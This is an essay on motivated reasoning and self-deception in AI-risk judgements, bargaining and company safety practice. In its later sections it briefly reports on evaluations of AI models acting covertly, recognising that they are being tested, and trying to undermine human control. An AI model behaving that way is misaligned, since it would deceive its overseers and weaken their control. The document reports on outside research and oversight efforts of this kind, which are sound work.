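Participants in these experiments gained by convincing listeners that they were right. In the talks between X and Y, X gains by convincing Y that X is sincere, but loses by convincing Y that X is right. If X's arguments bring Y's estimate down to 0.3, X pays 40 instead of 30, and below 0.3 there is no deal. The experiments are therefore good evidence that arguing for a position makes people believe it, but weaker evidence that the belief would win them a better split of a shared cost.

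### A lawsuit over a motorcycle accident

The best-known experiment on biased bargaining is a mock lawsuit that Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and two colleagues published in 1995. Participants worked in pairs, with one playing a motorcyclist suing for $100,000 and the other playing the car driver being sued. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real case in Texas, and they knew that a judge there had already decided how much, if anything, to award. Before bargaining, each wrote down what they considered a fair settlement and what they thought the judge had awarded.

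Of the pairs who learned their roles before reading the testimony, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of those who learned them afterwards. According to Schwardmann and colleagues, learning the roles first widened the gap between the two sides' ideas of a fair settlement by about $26,000, and between their guesses of what the judge would award by about $25,500.

Both groups had the same reasons to exaggerate once bargaining began. They differed only in whether they had a side while reading, so the extra failures to reach a deal must have come from what people believed, not from bluffing. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, conclude that bias arises when people evaluate information selectively.

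Only 47 pairs took part, so the percentages depend on a few failed negotiations. Hippel and Hoeppner repeated the experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (2019) and found an effect that Schwardmann and colleagues calculate was about half as large.

*Egocentric interpretations of fairness* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992), an earlier experiment on wage talks, found that the more biased the two sides were about what was fair, the longer their strikes lasted. Background information about the dispute made the bias worse, presumably because it gave each side more facts to choose from. This is worrying for talks about AI, where the evidence is plentiful and points in several directions. More encouragingly, the bias was smaller after the two sides had bargained.

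Babcock and Loewenstein also describe a study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Both sides cited salaries in comparable districts, but each tended to choose districts that favored its case. Disputes were more common where the two sides' choices differed more.

These studies all show what happens when both sides are biased (the bottom right of the table). They don't show whether a biased negotiator does better against an unbiased one. Researchers could find out by repeating the lawsuit experiment with one person in each pair learning their role before reading the case and the other afterwards. If the theory is right, the person who learned their role first should get more money when the pair settles, and the pair should settle less often.

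### What counts as fair in climate talks

Two states can fail to agree even if they share an estimate of the risk, because they may disagree about what is fair. Climate negotiators have argued for decades about how to divide the cost of cutting emissions. Countries could pay in proportion to their past emissions, present emissions, population or wealth, and there is a respectable moral argument for each rule.

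Suppose X produced 70% of past emissions but produces only 40% of today's, and the two states must again divide a cost of 100. X offers 40 because it thinks present emissions should determine the shares, while Y offers 30 because it thinks past emissions should. Their offers fall 30 short, although both sincerely hold these views, correctly put the risk at 0.4, and would each gain from paying anything below 80.

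In surveys that Kriss, Loewenstein, Wang and Weber published in 2011, American and Chinese students each favoured their own country when judging how the two should share the economic burden of limiting climate change. The disagreement mostly disappeared when the researchers described the same problem without naming the countries, so different principles alone don't explain it. But the participants were students, not treaty negotiators, and their answers were not binding.

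Lange, Löschel, Vogt and Ziegler (2010) came closer to real talks by surveying people involved in climate policy worldwide. Respondents tended to expect each country or bloc to support the fairness rules that were cheapest for it. The survey doesn't show whether governments believed in these rules or just found them convenient. A minister may choose the cheapest rule cynically, and her successor may inherit it and sincerely think it fair.

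People can also overestimate what they have already done. *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?* cites research finding that spouses overestimated their own contributions to chores such as shopping and making breakfast. A government that knows its own safety programme in detail but little about its rival's could make the same mistake without any wish to save money.

### How optimism can backfire

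People give less weight to the opinions of a known optimist. In Schwardmann and van der Weele's experiment, listeners who had received a short lesson in spotting lies no longer seemed to be impressed by speakers' confidence, though an error in the random feedback makes this result hard to interpret. This discounting would hurt a founder who wants investors to share her view, but not X. Y may think X's estimate is absurd, but it still has to pay 70 if it expects X to walk away otherwise.

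Y has a reason to change X's mind. If X's estimate returned to 0.4, Y would pay 50 instead of 70, so Y would gain from any joint test or report that restored that estimate and cost Y less than 20. X has the opposite incentive, and might find reasons to avoid a joint test without admitting its motive to itself.

Y could also become optimistic. Suppose many negotiators meet in random pairs, some of them realists at 0.4 and the others optimists at 0.2. Optimists do better on average as long as they make up less than two-thirds of the negotiators. If the more successful attitude kept spreading, the share of optimists would settle at two-thirds, where they would no longer have an advantage and four pairs in nine would fail to agree. The average gain would then be about 17, compared with 30 if everyone had stayed a realist.

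A sincere optimist also can't drop the belief when it gets in the way of a good deal. Suppose Y's parliament refuses to pay more than 55, so that X must pay at least 45. A bluffer would accept and gain 35. A sincere X thinks the measure is worth only 40 and turns it down. In Kohnz's *Self-Serving Biases in Bargaining*, one side makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and talks break down when that side doesn't understand its own bias. An optimist who understood its bias might leave more room for agreement, but would also be less firm.

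The belief can also harm X outside the negotiation. If X is equally optimistic about a danger that threatens only X, it might refuse protection that costs 50 and is really worth 80. X would then lose 30, more than the 20 it saved in the negotiation.

A government could try to get the advantage without these drawbacks by sending a negotiator who already thinks the risk is low, while its leaders keep their own higher estimate. Nobody would have to deceive themselves. But the leaders can overrule their negotiator, and if Y knows that, it will wait for them to do so.

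### The talks between the United States and China

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two governments' statements. Neither statement commits either country to a safety measure or divides the burden of one, so neither side has had much to gain from being optimistic so far.

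The leaders' later statements don't fit the theory well either. According to *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, a Romanian report, Donald Trump told NBC after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November that both countries were very concerned about the technology and wanted at least minimal safeguards. He admitted that the two sides hadn't defined those safeguards. A negotiator who wanted the other side to contribute more to safety would have reason to sound less worried. Trump has also called worries about AI a hoax, so his public remarks are a poor guide to what he believes. Nobody outside the Chinese government knows Xi's private estimate of the risk.

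Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said before the meeting that the two countries expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that in September Trump was reluctant to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

A country's hopes of winning the AI race can affect a negotiation in the same way as a low estimate of the risk. Suppose X and Y both put the risk at 0.4, but each expects to gain 40 from leading in AI if there is no deal. An agreement that required them to give up this gain would be worth only 80 − 40 = 40 to each, or 80 together, less than the 100 it costs. They can't both lead, so at least one is wrong. Lawsuits fail to settle for a similar reason when both sides expect to win in court.

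Some public statements suggest that the two countries could be in this position. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent estimates that China is "probably many years behind" in chips and calls an American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, who thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates any talks. Bessent's belief and the one McGuire attributes to China may both be reasonable, since a country can be far behind in chips and much closer in models. There is no public evidence that either government has deceived itself about the race, and McGuire is describing Chinese beliefs from outside.

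The incident channel may be the first part of the agreement that requires both sides to give something up. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a system that makes its companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one country notifies the other. A government would argue for a high threshold whether it sincerely thought most incidents harmless or had something to hide. A high threshold would spare its companies work and embarrassment and leave the other country with fewer warnings.

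## How can self-deception be told from lying and from honest disagreement?

Suppose three executives each tell a legislature that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 2%, while most outside forecasters put it at 10%. One is lying and privately agrees with the forecasters, one holds a motivated belief, and one honestly finds the forecasters' arguments weak.

Their testimony is identical, but a researcher with enough access could separate them. If she asked for confidential estimates and paid for accuracy, the liar would answer 10% and the others 2%. If all three then sold their shares and left the industry, the self-deceiver's estimate might drift up to 6%, while the honest dissenter's would stay at 2%. (The numbers are invented.)

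| | Liar | Self-deceiver | Honest dissenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public and private estimates | Differ | Agree | Agree |
| Effect of paying for accuracy | Reveals the private estimate | Little, unless more effort turns up clearer evidence | Little |
| Effect of changing the stake | Changes what she says but not what she believes | Changes both | Changes neither |
| Response to news | Believes good and bad news alike, but repeats only the good | Believes good news more readily, or forgets bad news sooner | Gives both the weight he thinks they deserve |
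| Easily available evidence | Looks, and may hide the result | Tends to avoid it | Looks, if he thinks it informative |
| Method that isolates the case | Compare public statements with confidential, paid estimates | Measure beliefs before and after assigning a stake at random | Change the evidence and the stake separately, and see whether only the evidence matters |

Paying people for accurate answers doesn't perfectly separate liars from self-deceivers, because Zimmermann's participants also recalled bad news better when he paid them enough. However, a liar can give the true figure at once, whereas a self-deceiver may have to go back to the evidence. Nobody could collect a reward for correctly predicting human extinction, so a researcher would have to ask about nearer events, such as a serious accident within a year.

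How people respond to good and bad news is the weakest sign, since Coutts found that people favoured good news even when they had no stake in it. Avoiding evidence is ambiguous too, because someone who honestly disagrees may skip a test they think is pointless. The best test is to change what people stand to gain from a belief and see whether the belief changes, provided that they don't choose that stake themselves, as recruits to AI companies do.

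### Why one person's reaction proves little

Suppose an engineer with shares in an AI company and a statistician with none both put the risk at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. A new study, taken at face value, should triple the odds and raise their estimates to 25%. Both multiply the odds by only 1.5 and end at about 14%. The statistician does so because she knows that the laboratory behind the study has exaggerated before. The engineer's reaction looks self-serving, but the estimates alone don't distinguish it from hers.

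*Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, a preprint by the political scientist Andrew Little, shows that this problem is general. For anyone whose wishes affect their beliefs, we can describe an unbiased person who would hold the same beliefs after any piece of news. Comparing how two camps respond to the same warning therefore can't show which is biased. The reverse is also true, so a perfectly logical account of someone's optimism doesn't rule out that wishes played a part in it.

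Experimenters can avoid the problem by using news of known reliability, such as a signal that is right two times in three, because there is then a correct way to respond to it. Warnings about AI don't come with a known reliability. Merola reports in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that most scholars now think a test can succeed only if the experimenter manipulates the motive itself.

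Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, found a way to detect motivated reasoning with realistic information. An unbiased person should reach the same conclusion whatever order the facts arrive in. If one finding triples the odds and another halves them, a person who starts at a 10% probability ends at about 14% either way. But if one of the facts creates a motive, the order can matter, because people who learn it early may interpret later facts in a biased way, while people who learn it last have already interpreted the others.

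In their first experiment, Americans judged real ballot propositions. The researchers varied which party's politicians supported each proposition, and whether participants learned this before or after reading reasons for and against. An endorsement from a participant's own party moved voting intentions more than twice as much as a reason in favour did. The order made no difference, so participants may simply have treated their party's support as a sign that the policy was good, rather than thinking tribally. Similarly, an engineer who becomes calmer because her colleagues are calm may just be trusting people she thinks are well informed.

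The second experiment left out the parties and told participants to argue for or against a proposition. Among those who learned their side after reading the information, people arguing in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than people arguing against. The gap was nearly 12% among those who knew their side from the start. Part of the extra gap seems to arise during the reading, as people who knew they would argue in favour became more favourable with each item. An order effect could also arise because facts at the beginning or end of a list are easier to remember, but it should then have appeared in the first experiment too.

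An AI company could run the same test on its staff by asking them to defend the release of a model, telling half of them about this task before they read the safety results and the other half afterwards. A difference between the two groups would show that the task biases people on average, but not that any particular employee was biased, so even a good experiment can't settle what one chief executive really believes.

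### Where the three cases run together

People often half-know things, so the table's single number for each private estimate is a simplification. An executive may say 2% in a confidential survey and mean it, yet feel uneasy enough to leave the room when a colleague brings up a bad test result. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, someone who knows she tends to bury bad news doesn't fully believe her own reassurance. Whether we call the executive a liar or a self-deceiver depends on how easily a higher figure comes to mind, which is a matter of degree.

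An organisation can also make a false statement without anyone lying. A security team may know about a serious breach while the communications department writes in good faith that there has been none. Asking the communications staff for their private estimates would reveal nothing, because they believe what they wrote. Someone may have arranged for them not to know, but large companies often fail to pass information between departments without anyone planning it.

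A company can bias its output by choosing what to publish. In 2023 researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, published a paper claiming to see "sparks" of general intelligence in OpenAI's GPT-4. Yarrow Bouchard, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that nobody can show the paper was insincere, but asks whether Microsoft would have published one that dismissed the same abilities as tricks. If it wouldn't, readers would get a slanted picture even if every author were honest.

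Lying can also turn into sincere belief. Little and Nunnari's participants became more convinced of a position the experimenters had assigned them, and so did the students in debating competitions. A spokesman who privately put the risk at 10% in 2023 but told interviewers it was 2% may believe the lower figure after three years of interviews. Little and Nunnari suggest that people who argue most, such as politicians and activists, may be the most prone to this. If so, both the company spokesman and the campaigner who debates him should be less certain than they are.

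### Those who warn have motives too

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, November 2025) attacked a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that predicts superhuman AI would kill everyone. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to speed up AI. Yudkowsky and Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns about the danger. Forum comments on the paper soon turned from the arguments to the motives of both sides.

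Nick Laing suspected motivated reasoning at Mechanize, whose founders could become very rich. Bouchard replied that the same accusation could be made against MIRI, which pays Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000. Its donors would probably stop giving if the two men announced that the risk from AI was tiny. Both sides earn their living from their position, so that is no reason to accuse only one of them.

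Thomas Kwa answered that what matters is how much a person would lose by changing their mind. He thought Yudkowsky could probably earn about as much elsewhere, while Matthew Barnett of Mechanize would probably become a billionaire if the company succeeded. This is a good reply about money, although another commenter pointed out that few jobs in charities or academic research pay anything like MIRI's salaries. It doesn't deal with status, friendship or a sense of mission. Barnett thought that people's social circles influence their views much more than money does, and someone known for predicting doom can lose as much standing as a founder by admitting a mistake.

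Both men also said their views came before their interests. Barnett pointed to hundreds of sceptical comments and posts from 2023 onwards, before he planned to start an AI company. Yudkowsky said he had sharply changed MIRI's mission twice. In 2001 he told his main funder, who had been paying for fast progress towards powerful AI, that making it safe might be a problem. In the early 2020s he gave up hope that technical research would succeed in time. He had also been given cryptocurrency, partly so that he could afford to change his mind again.

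These histories are evidence that money didn't create either man's original view. They are weaker evidence that it has no effect now, because a financial stake can also stop someone from giving up a belief he formed honestly. Barnett added that a man reasoning from self-interest could have kept quiet, or started a company that called itself safety-focused. A commenter named Nick K. replied that this counts against deliberate deception but not against self-deception, since people will give up a good deal to keep a flattering story about themselves.

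The theory gives one reason to treat the two sides differently. Dread makes both campaigners and founders want to believe that the risk is low. A campaigner who concludes that the risk is high has to live with that fear, so comfort can't explain her belief, though pride or loyalty might. But nobody has measured how strongly either group feels this dread.

Laing compared companies that push to accelerate AI with tobacco companies. Bouchard objected that there is an expert consensus on tobacco. We know that smoking is harmful from medical research, not from the tobacco companies' motive to deny it. The motive helps to explain why they kept denying it. A motive can explain a mistake once other evidence has shown that it is one.

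### How much a motive should count

A motive matters when we have to take someone's word for something, and an example shows how much. Suppose you think it equally likely that an AI system is dangerous or safe. A company spokesman would call it safe nine times in ten if it were safe, and six times in ten if it were dangerous. When he says it is safe, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 50% to

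0.6 / (0.6 + 0.9) = 40%.

Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a system is dangerous, and a spokesman's assurance that it is safe lowers that chance to 40%. The same assurance would lower it to 25% if it came from a tester with no stake who would call a safe system safe nine times in ten and a dangerous one safe only three times in ten. A campaigner who would sound the alarm nine times in ten about a dangerous system and six times in ten about a safe one raises the chance from 50% to 60%. If you hear both the spokesman and the campaigner, you are back at 50%.

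The motive makes each statement less informative, but it doesn't turn the spokesman's reassurance into evidence of danger or the campaigner's warning into evidence of safety. At worst, the speaker would say the same thing whatever the facts were, so you learn nothing from the statement. If the spokesman offers an argument or a test result that you can check yourself, his motive matters much less, although he may have left out other results.

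### Disagreements with other sources

People also disagree about AI risk because they know different things. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning, two-thirds of them academics. Sixty-three per cent had not heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the idea that preserving itself and gaining resources would help an AI system achieve almost any goal. The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with such concepts. Of those who knew about "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than people), 15% thought we could always switch off an AI that behaved badly, compared with 41% of the others.

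Some sceptics may therefore never have met the arguments they seem to reject. But knowing about instrumental convergence correlated only modestly (−0.23) with thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated, and accounted for about 5% of the variation in answers. The causation may also run the other way, because people who worry about AI read more about it. Field recruited most of the safety researchers through a fellowship in AI safety, whose members were likely to be both worried and well read.

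Unfamiliarity can itself be a form of wilful ignorance, and the survey can't rule that out. Field also gave participants a short passage to read, either one of three warnings about technology or a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Views hardly changed in any group. Either a few minutes' reading is too little to change views, or lack of knowledge wasn't the only reason for the sceptics' doubts. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted took part, and they may have been unusually interested in the subject.

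Industry staff have the most obvious stake, but their answers didn't fit a simple theory of self-interest. They agreed slightly more than academics that catastrophic risks are overstated (3.57 against 3.27 on a five-point scale), but less that safety work slows progress and wastes time (1.86 against 2.29). The survey included too few industry staff for either difference to mean much.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and early 2026. They compared each optimistic argument about existential risk with each pessimistic one and traced each disagreement to its root, a claim the two sides dispute independently of their other disagreements.

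| Type of root disagreement about existential risk | Share |
|---|---|
| Causes, such as whether good AI systems could contain a bad one | 40.1% |
| Forecasts, such as how quickly abilities will grow | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 19.0% |
| Values | 11.1% |

The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to progress gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, while Yampolskiy thinks a single failure could be final. More generally, optimists tend to see AI as something people design and therefore control, while pessimists expect it to develop abilities and goals that nobody planned. Field's respondents were similarly divided between those who see AI as a tool and those who see it as an agent.

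These differences are large enough to explain much honest disagreement. They don't rule out motives, and Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why the speakers argue as they do. Someone who wanted to believe that AI was safe would do better to adopt a hopeful forecast than to deny a fact that others can check, so motivated belief would also appear as disagreement about causes and forecasts. If optimists cared less about other people's lives, we might expect more disagreement about values, but speakers may hide their real reasons, and few would admit to that one on a podcast.

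### Blame and policy

We blame a liar for deceiving people and a self-deceiver for not examining the evidence properly when she could have. An honest dissenter who turns out to be wrong deserves little blame for his belief. He might still deserve some for acting alone on it if he knew that many competent people disagreed and would share the loss.

Lying, self-deception and honest disagreement also call for different responses. Forcing a company to publish its internal risk estimates would expose a liar, but a self-deceiver's internal estimates would match her public statements. More evidence should persuade an honest dissenter if it bears on the cause or forecast in dispute, whereas a self-deceiver may explain it away. Treating dissenters as liars drives out people who may be right, while liars who are mistaken for dissenters can call for further research indefinitely.

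A government doesn't always have to know which of the three executives it is facing, because a compulsory test, or a rule that makes companies pay for all the harm they cause, applies to all of them. It can also act without deciding whose estimate is sincere. Suppose that in the five-actor example it gives equal weight to an optimist's estimate of 1% and a pessimist's 25%, for an average of 13%. The safety measure costs 2 and removes a tenth of the risk of losing 500, so it is worth 6.5 on average. If the optimist is right, society loses 1.5 by adopting it, and if the pessimist is right, society gains 10.5. If the measure cost more than 6.5, the averaged estimate would favour doing without it, and the government would have a stronger reason to find out whom to believe.

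## What weakens self-serving beliefs about risk?

Developers' beliefs about risk matter even when a government orders a test, because developers make many judgements about danger that no rule covers, and someone who sincerely thinks a test is pointless is unlikely to look hard for what it might reveal. Economists and psychologists have tried several ways of making beliefs less self-serving. Most of their evidence comes from experiments on money, lawsuits and meat, so what would work in an AI company is partly guesswork.

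### Telling people what they have avoided

When people hold a convenient belief because they haven't looked at the evidence, showing it to them may weaken the belief. In *Willful Ignorance and Moral Behavior*, Epperson and Gerster (2026) studied this in a laboratory experiment and in university canteens, where people ate more meat from intensive farms if they stayed ignorant of how the farms worked. Those who preferred to avoid free information about the farms, probably because they expected it to bother them, responded especially strongly when they got it. But the effect on their behaviour vanished within two weeks.

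The diners may have forgotten what they learned, as Zimmermann's participants forgot their bad test results, or remembered it and gone back to their old lunch anyway. Either way, a briefing for a company's managers that wore off as quickly would need repeating every two weeks, and the managers might get used to it.

Telling people about the bias seems to do even less. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) reran the mock lawsuit over the motorcycle accident and explained self-serving bias to some participants before they bargained. The warning did not change their estimates or how often they settled, apparently because they expected the bias in their opponents but not in themselves. A talk on motivated reasoning at an AI company could likewise give staff another reason to distrust their critics.

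Information works better on people who were merely mistaken. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, used internal data and staff interviews to estimate that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Some experts had expected this to happen later and changed their minds, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI systems building their own successors). The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and METR's own team hadn't expected much either. None of them had an obvious wish to underrate the pace. Mowshowitz is puzzled that anyone was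 surprised, since people inside the companies had been saying the same thing for months.

### Taking away the choice not to know

A company could also run a safety test by default, or a law could require it, so that nobody has to ask for the result. In an essay for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Linh Vu, who led the review of 22 experiments on wilful ignorance, reports that 55% of people chose generously when they could see how their choice affected someone else. When they had to click to find out, 39% did.

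Requiring people to see the information can therefore recover at most about 16 points. The other 45% took the extra dollar even though they could see the harm. In AI, a compulsory test would make some self-deceivers careful, while others would knowingly free-ride.

People may also try to get around the rule. Reynolds (2023) reports in *Why do we engage in wilful ignorance?* that in some of the experiments, 20% to 40% of participants said they would pay to stay ignorant. A manager who wants to stay ignorant but has to run a test can choose an easy one, or schedule it too late for the result to matter. Courts that treat failing to test as carelessness have the same problem, because even a poor test counts as testing.

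Two of the studies Reynolds describes suggest that people avoid information less when ignorance can't serve as an excuse. The researchers waited until participants had revealed how generous they were before asking whether they wanted the information, and about 80% were willing to find out. Vu also suggests moralising less, because presenting a choice as a test of character threatens people's self-image, though she says researchers still need to test the idea. An AI company might find out more by treating a dangerous result as a routine engineering fault than as proof that somebody was reckless.

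### Deciding in advance what would count

Someone who has seen a worrying result, and knows how much she would have to give up to act on it, can usually find a reason why it doesn't count. This is harder if she has already written down which results would count and what she would do about them.

In *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?*, Silvia Saccardo and Marta Serra-Garcia (2023) studied whether people want to limit their own ability to distort evidence. More than 9,000 participants advised clients on which of two products to choose and could earn a commission for recommending one of them. Advisers find it harder to read the evidence on quality in their own favour if they see it before they learn about the commission. About 30% of participants preferred to see the evidence first, while over 40% preferred the order that made distortion easier, even at a cost to themselves. When Saccardo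 and Serra-Garcia assigned the order at random, seeing the evidence first reduced self-serving advice only among people who had preferred that order.

If AI developers are similar, fixed rules will mostly help companies that already want to be honest with themselves. Several developers have written such rules into their safety frameworks as capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company promises stronger safeguards. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic's threshold for automated research is the point where its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development. In August 2026 it said it didn't believe its models had reached this threshold.

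METR's estimate that the pace of progress has doubled falls exactly on this threshold. But METR attributes only about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's AI. Counting only that share, the AI adds 0.8 years of progress to the usual one, for a total of 1.8 years in one, just below the threshold. The same calculation gives 1.24 with METR's lowest estimate and 2.6 with its highest. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. So even a numerical threshold leaves room for a motivated reading, because someone has to measure the quantity and decide what to include.

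A company can also redefine its risk thresholds. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records new definitions of two thresholds, one for automated AI research and one for novel biological and chemical weapons. The new definitions may be better, since a first attempt to define a danger that nobody has seen is unlikely to be right. But a company that redefines a threshold as its models approach it already knows which definition would benefit it, and this could bias its choice, as with an adviser who learns about a commission before judging the options.

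Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects that if a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, its developer will change the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. He would like companies to honour thresholds even when they think a case shouldn't count. One reason to do so is that a rule people follow only when they agree with it can't correct their judgement. The drawback is that a badly drawn threshold would make a company spend money and effort on a danger that isn't there. A company could reduce this conflict by applying new definitions only to models it has not yet begun to train.

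### Listing the weaknesses of one's own case

In *Creating Convergence*, some participants had to list the weaknesses of their own case after learning their side and reading the testimony, but before bargaining. The exercise cut the average gap between the two sides' guesses of what the judge had awarded from about $22,000 to under $5,000, and the share of pairs who failed to settle from 35% to 4%. Writing the best possible argument for the other side didn't help. Perhaps people can argue for an opponent without believing the argument, but find it harder to dismiss a weakness they identified themselves.

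The experiment was small, and when other researchers repeated the original lawsuit study, they found a bias about half as large. The participants were also students who had a few dollars at stake and had held their positions for less than an hour.

AI developers already do something like this in writing. Anthropic's August report has a chapter on misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions. The chapter makes eight claims in support of its conclusion, then lists four ways it could be wrong. For example, models may be better at acting covertly than the company believes, or may recognise more often that they are being tested. Claude, the company's own model, reviewed the assessment, and the chapter includes that review.

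But the participants in Babcock and her colleagues' study made their lists before they settled on a price, and a list that a company writes after deciding to use a model can't influence that decision. It is also easy to list trivial weaknesses insincerely. An outsider may find the important ones. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February edition, concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. In May METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to change the public version.

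### Paying for accuracy

Rewards for accuracy helped people in Bonn remember bad news, but didn't reduce bias among the students who predicted wheat prices or the student debaters. Bénabou describes an experiment in which Danica Mijovic-Prelec and Drazen Prelec paid people for accurate predictions about an event they could not influence. The participants still reversed their predictions when their stake in the outcome changed.

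A strong financial interest in accuracy doesn't rid professional investors of self-serving beliefs. In a study Bénabou cites, mutual fund managers traded more boldly after a good year, as if it had proved their skill, but didn't become noticeably more cautious after a bad one. The managers who had done well then tended to do worse. Ordinary investors check their portfolios online far more often on days the market is up.

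An AI company could pay staff for correctly forecasting events that will soon be settled, such as the number of serious incidents in the next three months. In Brunnermeier and Parker's model, bias grows in proportion to the employee's stake divided by the reward for accuracy, so an employee with $1 million in shares would need a reward a hundred times as large as a colleague with $10,000 in shares to be equally accurate. In Mayraz's model, no reward would be large enough. And if the forecasters also decide what counts as an incident, a reward for accuracy gives them a reason to overlook some.

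### Protecting people who object

Bénabou's curse of Cassandra suggests that a group that has already committed itself will want to silence anyone who brings bad news. He concludes that groups should bind themselves early, with measures such as free speech guarantees, whistleblower protections, or an appointed devil's advocate. These measures have to be hard to repeal, because the group will most want to drop them when they are needed.

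Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has barred frontier AI developers from punishing staff who work on serious safety risks if they report a substantial danger to the authorities or to managers who can deal with it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell the person who used it how the company is responding. Other employees have to rely on older laws, which mainly protect people who report something illegal. The European Union's AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act.

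Neither law was written for conversations with outside researchers, which are the subject of the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals. Mikita Balesni, one of the three people dismissed, said former colleagues feared that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC report reprinted by Formosa Deportiva. OpenAI disputes his account.

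Legal protection also doesn't help when everyone at a company sincerely believes that all is well, because nobody has anything to report. Appointing a devil's advocate might help in that case. The student debaters came to believe the side they had drawn at random, so a company that picked staff by lot to argue against a release might end up with a few people who really doubted it. But arguing for a release is equally effective at making people believe in it, and most companies already pay many people to do that.

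### Giving the judgement to someone without the stake

Participants who read the motorcycle case before they knew which side they were on were much more likely to settle. An AI company's staff already know which side they are on, but the company can show the evidence to outsiders, as Anthropic and OpenAI promised to do in September 2026.

Both companies first sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Six METR staff now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams, except to customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can insist on narrow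 redactions, which METR can publicly question. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has less access and needs approval to publish.

OpenAI followed on 16 November, the same week California sued it over the Hugging Face breach and what the state's attorney general called other losses of control. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether its models try to undermine human control. Members of Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own tests. METR will examine OpenAI's largest training run of one kind, and Goodfire will study the inner workings of OpenAI's models, mainly for the company's own researchers.

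The NPR report *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) explains why critics think this falls short of Altman's promise. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Assessors also can't read the internal Slack. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says employees are the people who "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

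These limits matter less for correcting an honest overestimate of how safe a model is, where test results and training data may be enough, than for discovering that a company is lying, which requires private conversations and internal messages. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's terms, under which OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.

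The reviews so far suggest that outsiders judge risk differently, though not always more pessimistically. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* without redactions, under older terms that let Anthropic veto or redact a review. After feedback from Anthropic, they made only minor changes to the wording and some of the methodology, and kept their conclusions.

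Anthropic used its right to redact much more heavily in November, removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the speed-up. METR could still publish its main conclusions. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said many of those conclusions matched his own and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster. He may be right, but outsiders who doubt METR's figure now have to take METR's word for it.

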